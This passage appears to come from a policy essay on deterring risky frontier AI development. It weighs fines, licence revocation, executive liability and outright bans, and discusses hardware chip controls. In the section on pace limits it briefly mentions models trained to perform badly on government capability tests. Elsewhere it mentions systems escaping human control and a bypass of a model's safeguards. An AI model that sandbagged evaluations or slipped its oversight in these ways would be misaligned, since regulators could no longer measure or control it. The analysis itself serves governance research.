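The threat of revocation deters managers only if they think it is likely enough to happen. Suppose the regulator catches half of all breaches and would revoke the licence for one in ten of those it catches. A breach then has a 5 percent chance of leading to revocation, just above the 4 percent minimum in the worked example. If managers think the regulator would revoke the licence for only one in twenty of the breaches it catches, they will put the chance at 2.5 percent, which is too low to deter them.

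The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the best-known company to lose its business this way. It had about 85,000 staff when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. The judge imposed the maximum fine of $500,000, roughly half an hour of the firm's revenue. But a convicted firm could not audit companies listed on American stock markets, and many clients had left as soon as prosecutors brought the charge. Andersen gave up its right to audit listed companies that August and soon had almost no business left. The capped fine hardly mattered, because the firm's income depended on its permission to audit and its reputation.

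In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury, but the firm could not be rebuilt. That same year KPMG, one of the four remaining large accounting firms, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to postpone the charge in return for $456 million and later dropped it. Many observers thought prosecutors wanted to avoid cutting the number of large auditors to three. If so, Andersen's collapse had made the threat of convicting another large firm less believable.

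Andersen was also unusual. *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2013) found that no publicly traded company failed because of a criminal conviction between 2001 and 2010. Most companies don't need a regulator's approval to sell their products. AI developers don't either, though they would if a law such as the MONITOR Act passed.

Banks need a licence to operate, and this helped protect HSBC from a conviction. In 2012 the bank admitted that weak controls had let drug traffickers launder money through its American business. A conviction for money laundering would have forced regulators to consider closing its American bank, and British officials warned that a prosecution could set off a financial crisis. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported in 2016 that Justice Department leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring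 charges. HSBC instead paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit. The threat of closure was supposed to make the law stricter, but it made officials less willing to seek a conviction.

Governments are more willing to halt part of a business for a limited time. In 1987 the American nuclear regulator shut the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years, but its customers got their electricity from other plants. An AI regulator could similarly forbid a developer to release new models while its existing ones kept serving hospitals and banks. The developer would still lose its lead. Representative Trahan's bill allows such partial orders, which can apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access.

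American government restrictions have already led a major developer to suspend leading models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. The case shows that officials will act against a major developer for a few weeks while customers can switch to other companies, but not that they would do so for longer or if customers had no alternative.

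Halts must also be predictable to deter developers. A developer compares its chance of losing permission if it breaks the rules with its chance if it obeys them. If the first is 10 percent and the second is 7 percent, breaking the rules adds only 3 percentage points, or $15 billion of expected loss in the worked example, which is less than the $20 billion racing gain. In an August 2026 letter, announced in Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. If they are right, stopping models more often would deter little until developers knew how to avoid a halt.

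Anthropic's draft would write the government's reluctance into the law by requiring the court to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public before blocking a model. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A developer could therefore make a blocking order less likely by quickly getting as many people as possible to depend on its model. Any law that lets a regulator weigh disruption has some of this problem. Requiring developers to help customers prepare a substitute would reduce it.

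### Why punish managers when the company already pays

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?*, argue that it can be worthwhile for the state to punish employees even when their company pays for all the harm. A company that pays for its employees' offences has a reason to discipline them, but it can only cut their pay, sue them or dismiss them. These penalties may not be enough to control employees whose assets are worth much less than the harm they could cause, whereas the state can also imprison them.

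Their typical offender is an employee whom the company would like to restrain, but the person who skips an AI safety test may be the chief executive, acting as the shareholders wish. Personal sanctions can still help in that case if the company cannot pay a fine. The nearly bankrupt developer discussed earlier had almost nothing to lose, but its chief executive could still lose her savings, career and freedom.

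Personal sanctions also help when managers don't bear the company's losses. Suppose a head of product will earn a $50 million bonus if a model ships this year, owns no shares, and expects to leave before the courts decide any appeal. A $40 billion fine on the company would cost this person nothing. If q were 50 percent, a personal sanction as bad as losing $100 million would be enough, because it only has to outweigh the manager's own gain, not the company's $20 billion. Such sanctions are less necessary for founders with large shareholdings, who already lose money when the company is fined.

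Evidence from nineteenth-century America suggests that managers are more careful when their own wealth is at risk. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied New England banks whose managers could be personally liable for losses. New laws had protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks run by managers who married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest for managers with rich wives. This is fairly good evidence because the protection depended on the wedding date, though the managers risked only money, not their lives.

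### Clawback, indemnities and insurance

Clawback, which means taking back pay already awarded, is too weak by itself to remedy bonuses that reward haste. If the state recovers the $50 million bonus half the time, the head of product still expects to keep $25 million. An additional personal fine of $50 million each time the bonus is recovered would reduce that expected gain to zero.

Withholding a bonus is easier than recovering it, so British rules make banks defer part of senior managers' bonuses for several years. In a laboratory experiment at the Bank of England, by Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka, people took less risk when they could lose a bonus after bad results. The effect weakened when the bonus depended on hitting a target, including a target based on other people's results. An AI executive whose shares pay off only if the company beats its rivals is in a similar position.

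Companies can also protect their managers from fines. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer who acted in good faith, and buy insurance even for sums it is not allowed to reimburse. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which non-employee directors of public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money.

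A statute can forbid companies from covering their executives' fines. Under the American law against bribing foreign officials, a company may not pay an executive's fine, and British financial rules prohibit both reimbursement and insurance for fines imposed by regulators. A company could still raise salaries in advance. A developer that stood to gain $20 billion from racing could pay ten executives $100 million each for accepting the risk and keep $19 billion.

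Prison sentences and bans from office are harder to offset with money than fines. A ban takes away a career in the industry, which a billionaire founder may value more than another year's pay. It would have to cover any senior role in frontier AI, or the founder could move to a rival. Insurance can't spare an executive from serving a prison sentence, though a company could still try to pay someone to risk one.

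### Laws that already hold managers responsible

The strictest model is the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law. Prosecutors need only show that a manager had the authority to prevent or correct an offence and did not, even if the manager took no part in it and did not know about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees for a rodent infestation in a warehouse, although he argued that he had delegated the matter. The trial judge had fined him $50 on each of five counts.

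Jack and Peter DeCoster ran an egg company whose products caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, and a judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, although the government had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. A first offence under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law they broke, normally carries at most a year in prison. The responsible corporate officer doctrine holds executives liable for violations they had the authority to prevent. Courts apply it only to certain statutes, so Congress would be wise to write it into any AI law explicitly, as it did in the Clean Water Act.

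Britain has tried a milder approach in banking since 2016, following complaints after the 2008 financial crisis that executives had escaped blame by pointing to collective decisions. Regulators must approve each bank's senior managers, and every manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, but they have to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove their innocence.

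The Prudential Regulation Authority (2020), which supervises British banks, reported in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* that about 95 percent of firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group. Fines on individuals have been rare and modest. In 2018 regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of TSB about £82,000 over a computer failure that locked customers out of their accounts. If the regime changed behaviour, it may have done so mainly by making clear who would be held responsible for a failure.

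Under British law, a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also be imprisoned for up to seven years. Prosecutors do not appear to have used this offence. It applies only after a bank has failed, so a similar law for AI would be useless against an unrecoverable catastrophe. Drafters of an AI law should borrow Britain's requirement for a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, but make it a crime to take a forbidden risk, whether or not harm follows.

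The July FRONTIER Act would require an auditor to examine which senior staff a developer has put in charge of its safety framework and whether they have enough power to carry it out. But the bill's penalties for breaking the framework apply to the company, and its criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations of an emergency order. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives no maximum sentence. A chief executive who skips a test before the government has noticed any danger would commit no crime under that clause. Someone who knowingly lies in a report filed with the government could face up to five years in prison under an older federal law against false statements.

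### Executives who already risk their lives

Prison sentences have an upper limit, just as fines are limited by a company's assets. An executive who releases an AI system she believes might kill everyone has already accepted a risk of death, so the threat of prison may seem unlikely to stop her.

A prison sentence can still deter an executive who fears dying in the catastrophe more. She has decided that the benefits of releasing the model outweigh her risk of dying, so the penalty only has to outweigh the benefit that remains. Suppose she expects to live another 40 years and sees a 1 percent chance of a fatal catastrophe, an average loss of 0.4 years of life. A 50 percent chance of two years in prison is an average loss of one year of freedom. Most people would rather lose a year of freedom than a year of life, but the expected loss of freedom is large enough to matter next to the expected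 loss of life.

This argument is stronger when developers are racing. If a rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway, an executive can't reduce the risk of death by holding back, so that risk cancels out of the decision, as ruin does in Tan's model. The risk of prison still counts, because the executive can avoid it by not releasing the system.

People also tend to neglect remote dangers, but an investigation likely to begin within months is harder to ignore. A long sentence that courts rarely impose would therefore lose much of prison's deterrent effect. But the evidence that quick and likely punishment works better is mixed. In Hawaii's HOPE programme, judges immediately jailed people on probation for a few days if they failed a drug test. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) found that participants were 55 percent less likely to be arrested for a new crime. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues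 (2016) tested similar programmes in four other American states and found no overall reduction in arrests. Executives have more to lose than most people on probation, but nobody has run such a trial on them.

The threat of prison may also fail to deter an executive who thinks a careless rival will destroy the world unless she wins. She might accept jail to prevent that, but she can't train and release a model alone. Suppose five named managers must each certify that the tests took place, and each has a 30 percent chance of refusing to sign a false statement. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 83 percent. It would be lower for a founder who has chosen loyal colleagues.

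### Fairness, recruitment and concealment

The responsible corporate officer doctrine can punish people who did nothing most of us would call wicked. A chief executive with thousands of staff can't check every test herself. The British regime's "reasonable steps" defence meets much of this objection, and *Park* also protects a manager who was powerless to prevent the offence. The opposite danger is that a developer will make a junior safety officer legally responsible while more senior people keep the power. To prevent this, a law could require the chief executive to approve each major release personally.

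Strict personal liability might also put off careful candidates, leaving the jobs to people who enjoy risk or don't believe in the danger. Some candidates might move to countries without such laws. Large British banks have still found senior managers since 2016, though those managers rarely face anything worse than a fine. Limiting prison to people who knowingly skip a required test or lie about the result would give a careful manager little to fear.

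A crime that depends on knowledge gives managers a reason not to find out. An executive who never asks for the test results can later deny having known about them. The *Park* rule removes that advantage because ignorance is no defence, but it gives someone who has discovered a breach more reason to hide it. Combining modest penalties for failing to supervise with prison for deliberate deception may work better.

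Criminal cases are also hard to win, which lowers q. Since 2002 the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their accounts, and face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company where a $2.7 billion accounting fraud took place, was the first to stand trial under that law. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. Regulators need less proof to impose a civil fine or a ban, so those sanctions may deter more than a long sentence that prosecutors seldom obtain.

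Employees who know about a breach could raise q considerably. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. Yet the summary of the July FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no protection for whistleblowers. Without it, an engineer who reported a skipped test could lose her job and her shares in the company, while colleagues who kept quiet would profit from the breach. Protecting her from dismissal and compensating her for any forfeited shares would cost the state very little compared with the fines at stake.

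## The case that only prohibition works

Fines, suspensions and prison sentences all leave a developer free to break the rule and accept the consequences. Some people think nobody should have that choice when the harm could be human extinction. They want governments to ban the most dangerous AI, and some also want them to control AI chips so tightly that nobody could build it.

### Who wants a ban, and what they say about fines

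The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. The statement does not mention fines or liability. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted it in a draft bill the following March.

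In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it, and that everyone, including the builders, will then die. They propose an international treaty to supervise large collections of advanced chips, which governments would uphold with military force if necessary. Their remedy does not rely on fines or liability.

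Aguirre expects lawsuits to take years and to end in "fines that are inconsequential to these companies". He also writes that liability is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk to the public. But his plan combines hard limits on computing power with strict liability, personal liability for executives and court orders to halt dangerous work. His objection to slow lawsuits and small fines doesn't rule out a very large penalty for taking a forbidden risk.

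In September 2026, two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Twelve days later there was still no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

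### Four ways a fine could fail

None of these sources sets out a complete case against fines, but their arguments suggest four separate claims.

**A fine lets a developer pay to take the risk.** If the only consequence of skipping a test is a $40 billion fine, a company that expects to earn $100 billion can treat the fine as a business expense. The people who might die have not agreed to the risk, and the money goes to the state, not to them.

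**A developer may stand to gain more than it can be made to pay.** Aguirre thinks AI companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's economic output, which he puts at $100 trillion a year. One percent of that would be $1 trillion a year, more than OpenAI's total value in March 2026. A developer that succeeded might also become too powerful to punish. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes systems that could overthrow the US government, and an overthrown government could not collect a fine.

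**A catastrophe caused by one failure of deterrence cannot be undone.** Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs after launch. Even a very good deterrent fails to prevent some offences. Suppose developers face 1,000 tempting chances to break a safety rule over a decade, and a fine deters them 99 percent of the time. They would still break the rule ten times. If each breach has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10 percent. A 99 percent compliance rate would be excellent for tax law, but it may be too low when a breach could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe.

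**Sanctions deter only people who believe the danger is real or expect the rules to be enforced.** Managers who doubt the danger will ignore liability, and those who expect to escape detection will ignore fines. A founder who believes that superintelligence will soon make courts and money irrelevant may ignore both liability and fines.

### Charging for risk and forbidding it

Only some fines let a developer pay for the right to take a risk. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), Cooter calls a charge for permitted conduct a price and a punishment for forbidden conduct a sanction. He recommends prices where officials can measure the harm accurately, and sanctions where they know how people should behave but cannot easily put a figure on the harm. An AI catastrophe is closer to the second case, since it is easier to agree that a developer should run a test than to agree on a dollar value for extinction.

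Prices and sanctions also differ in how much it matters if the amount is set wrong. If the law charges a price for risk and sets it at half the right level, developers will take too much risk. With a sanction, the developer's cost jumps as soon as it breaks the law. In the worked example, the developer obeys whether the fine is $50 billion or $200 billion. Changing the legal requirement has a much larger effect, because companies tend to do what the law requires and no more. So once the fine is large enough, a drafter should worry less about its exact size than about whether the required test is any good.

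A $1 million fine for conduct that earns billions is, in practice, the price of engaging in that conduct. A developer can't expect to profit from taking the risk if the expected fine exceeds the gain.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with rules that apply beforehand. Lawsuits work better when companies understand the risks better than the regulator does, and they usually cost less because courts act only after something has gone wrong. Rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Both are true of an unrecoverable catastrophe. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason for caution about detailed rules, but the cost of supervising a handful of companies is small compared with the danger.

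Shavell's argument supports acting before the harm occurs. A government can do this by requiring a test or by banning the technology, and the choice depends on how serious a risk would remain after testing.

### Losses with no upper limit

The economist Martin Weitzman offered a reason to treat even a small remaining risk as intolerable. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he showed that expected losses can be infinite if the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly as their severity increases. Society would then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to make its future safer. He called this the "dismal theorem". His article is about the climate, but he lists runaway computer systems among a few other dangers that might be comparable.

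A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, a 0.1 percent chance of one costing $100 trillion, a 0.01 percent chance of one costing $1,000 trillion, and so on. Each disaster adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each disaster were instead 100 times less likely than the one before, they would add $100 billion, $10 billion, $1 billion and so on, for a total of about $111 billion. Weitzman's own proof depends on how much people would value an extra dollar in a world where they had almost nothing left.

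The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and how people value extreme losses. Weitzman didn't recommend spending everything on prevention. He accepted that the loss must have some limit, but warned that the results of a cost-benefit analysis could depend heavily on where the analyst set that limit.

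The theorem is a good reason not to base a fine on the expected harm, because there may be no defensible figure for it. It matters less for a fine based on the developer's gain, which is finite. It also doesn't prove that a ban is better, because somebody might still build the system in secret, and a ban might prevent AI from averting some other disaster. If a fine and a ban both carry an infinite expected loss, the theorem gives no way to rank them.

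### A ban also needs penalties

Under Sanders and Casar's bill, a company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. These threats have the same limits as the penalties for breaking a testing rule.

A ban may even need a larger penalty than a testing rule, because the developer gives up more by complying. In the worked example, the developer gained only $20 billion by skipping the test. If the system itself is worth $400 billion to the developer, even a penalty of its entire $500 billion would deter it from breaking a ban only if the state caught at least 80 percent of violations.

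Violations of a ban may be easier to prove than violations of a testing rule. Under a testing rule, the government may have to show that a test was inadequate while the company's experts insist it was fine. Under a ban on training runs above a certain size, the government only has to show that such a run took place, which is hard to hide when the run needs a huge data centre.

### Making the forbidden work impossible

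The argument for prohibition is much stronger if the government can physically stop the work, because the size of the reward and the developer's beliefs then make no difference. Banks, for example, lock their vaults as well as relying on the threat of prison to deter robbers.

Aguirre proposes building controls into advanced AI chips, which very few companies can make. ASML alone builds the machines needed to produce them, and TSMC manufactures most of them. Each chip would run only with permission from a "governor", by default the company that sells it. The governor would license a certain amount of computing at a time, and the chip would stop when the licence ran out. Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

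The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the computer that sent the request.

Suppose the law limits training to 10²⁷ calculations, as Aguirre suggests, and a developer starts a run that would reach 10²⁸ after 100 days. The run passes the limit on the tenth day. If the governor detects this at once and each licence lasts a week, the run stops by day 17, when it is less than a fifth complete. If the only deterrent were a fine, the developer could finish the run and contest the penalty afterwards.

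Locked chips would still require penalties, because the government would have to compel chip makers to install the locks and compel governors to use them. But a chip maker usually has less to gain from a forbidden training run than the developer does, so a smaller penalty should be enough. Aguirre notes that AI hardware is a fairly small part of most chip makers' business, though not of Nvidia's.

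Existing chip controls have not been fully effective. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Aguirre accepts that the most secure locks would require new generations of chips. Chips already in data centres would have to rely on software updates, which are probably easier to defeat.

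### What a ban gives up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their systems and on how societies govern them, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Amodei heads Anthropic and has a commercial interest in this view. If he is right, though, a rule that forces developers to be careful could keep most of the benefits that a ban would sacrifice.

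Aguirre agrees that some cures would arrive later under his plan, and he sees this as a real drawback. He thinks narrower AI tools could provide most of what people want, and that society could still build superintelligence later if someone found a safe way to do it.

A rough calculation supports him on short delays. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would cause about 6 million deaths, or less than 0.1 percent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. But if nobody used the extra year for safety research, the ban would only postpone the same risk.

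A ban could also drive the work abroad. Aguirre accepts that developers can usually get round a national ban by moving, so he wants an international agreement that includes at least the United States and China. His plan would let the United States lift its pause if other countries refused to join. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That is plausible while American companies lead, but it would stop being true if Chinese companies caught up.

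### Where to draw the line

A ban has to define what it forbids in terms a developer and a court can check. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet that definition, while a developer could argue that no model does until it can perform every human task. Developers also can't be certain of a model's abilities before training it, so an honest company might violate the ban by accident.

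Computing power is much easier to measure, but a fixed limit on it becomes less useful as developers find more efficient methods. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, developers would need only about a hundredth as much computing after five years, and a limit of 10²⁷ calculations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ to keep out the same models. Eventually the limit would be low enough to cover computers that ordinary businesses own.

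### Testing first, then deciding

A less drastic option is to let developers try a system on a small scale before the government decides whether to allow it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither requiring approval nor requiring tests alone produced the best outcome for society. When tests were cheap, combining them with liability came close, even if the developer could pay for only part of the harm. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* concluded that single measures, such as banning risky applications, were unlikely to work.

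Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have since revised their model and reached a different conclusion. The new version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a developer that can sell an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a small group first. Each person who uses the system may harm everybody else, but nobody knows by how much. Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm it suffers itself.

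Suppose there are 99 households and the developer suffers as much harm as one of them, so it counts only a hundredth of the total. If the system is worth $50 to each user, the developer will release it as long as it expects each user to do less than $50 of harm to each household. But release benefits society only if that expected harm is less than 50 cents.

Making the developer pay for all the harm afterwards solves this problem if the developer and society agree about the risk. But if the developer expects only a tenth of the harm that society does, it will release the system whenever society's estimate is below $5, which is ten times the correct cutoff. Charging for the expected harm in advance does not help either, because the right charge depends on what the developer believes, and the developer has a reason to lie about that.

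In the revised model, the best policy has two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system immediately or must test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. As an example of a limited release, Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

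These results count against relying on liability for harm, but not against a fine for releasing a system without approval. The regulator would probably need such a fine to enforce its decisions.

In the model, the case for prohibition is stronger when a release cannot be undone. Information from a small trial then comes too late to be useful, and the best trial size is zero. The regulator should allow a full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise allow nothing. If a system might escape human control during the trial itself, this means banning it until somebody finds a safer way to learn about it. Aguirre would stop such systems before anyone develops them, because a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it.

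### Limiting how fast AI improves

Governments could also slow development without stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to do this. Lifland and colleagues call this approach "pacing", which they define as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed.

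The SAFE AI Act draft would give this power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The center could require developers to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such research could advance AI too fast for regulators to follow, because AI systems would be improving their own successors.

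Limits on capabilities target the danger more directly, but they need a reliable way to measure capabilities. A developer that wanted to grow faster could train its models to do badly on the government's tests. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but a limit on them has to account for improvements in methods. If a developer is allowed to double its computing power each year while its methods become 2.5 times as efficient, its effective computing power grows fivefold each year and 125-fold in three years. To hold effective growth to a doubling each year, the developer would have to cut its actual computing power by 20 percent a year.

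The main advantage of a pace limit is that a developer can breach it without causing a disaster. If a developer triples a model's capabilities when the limit was a doubling, the regulator can fine the developer and make it wait. Other developers would see the punishment, and the regulator could raise a fine that proved too small. This partly answers the objection that deterrence has only one chance to work, as long as the limit is well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. If automated research could take a model from a small breach to a dangerous level within days, the regulator might have no time to react.

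A pace limit on every company would also address conduct that liability can hardly reach. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes information about its model and so helps slower companies catch up. The leaders may then hurry and take less care, but he thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to make the publishing developer pay for the consequences. A shared limit would give the leaders less opportunity to speed up in response.

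### When a ban does better than a large fine

The choice between a ban and a large fine for skipping a required test depends mostly on whether the test works and how often developers would break each rule. Suppose an untested system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a good test reduces this to 0.1 percent. Suppose also that a developer facing the fine has a 5 percent chance of skipping the test, and that under a ban, the chance that somebody secretly builds the system without testing it is either 2 percent or 20 percent.

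| Does the test work? | Chance that somebody breaks the ban | Chance of catastrophe with a test and a large fine | Chance of catastrophe with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2% | 0.145% | 0.02% |
| Yes | 20% | 0.145% | 0.2% |
| No | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| No | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |

If the test works, the fine is safer than the ban when the chance of somebody breaking the ban is above 14.5 percent. Below that, the ban is safer, but society loses the benefits of the tested system. If that chance is 2 percent, the ban reduces the risk by 0.125 percentage points compared with the fine, which is worth $12.5 billion if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The ban is then worthwhile only if the system's benefits are worth less than $12.5 billion. This comparison can't be made for extinction, because there is no dollar figure for its cost.

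If the test doesn't work, the full 1 percent risk would remain even if fines made every developer comply. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban is strongest here, because it doesn't depend on whether fines deter companies. They think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so no test could show that it was.

The prize may also be too large for any fine to deter. The developer would then skip the test every time, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 1 percent, even if a good test existed. But a ban that relied on the same penalties would fail too. A ban could keep violations down to 2 percent only if the government could physically stop the work, for example by controlling the chips, and if other countries did the same.

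A large fine is the better choice if the test works, the developer has more to lose than to gain, and the state is likely to catch a breach. The case for a fine is stronger if a ban would push the work into secret or foreign projects. A government could start with a ban on AI that nobody yet knows how to test, and replace the ban later. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only after the public supported the work and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. By then regulators might have a test worth requiring, which they could enforce with a large fine.
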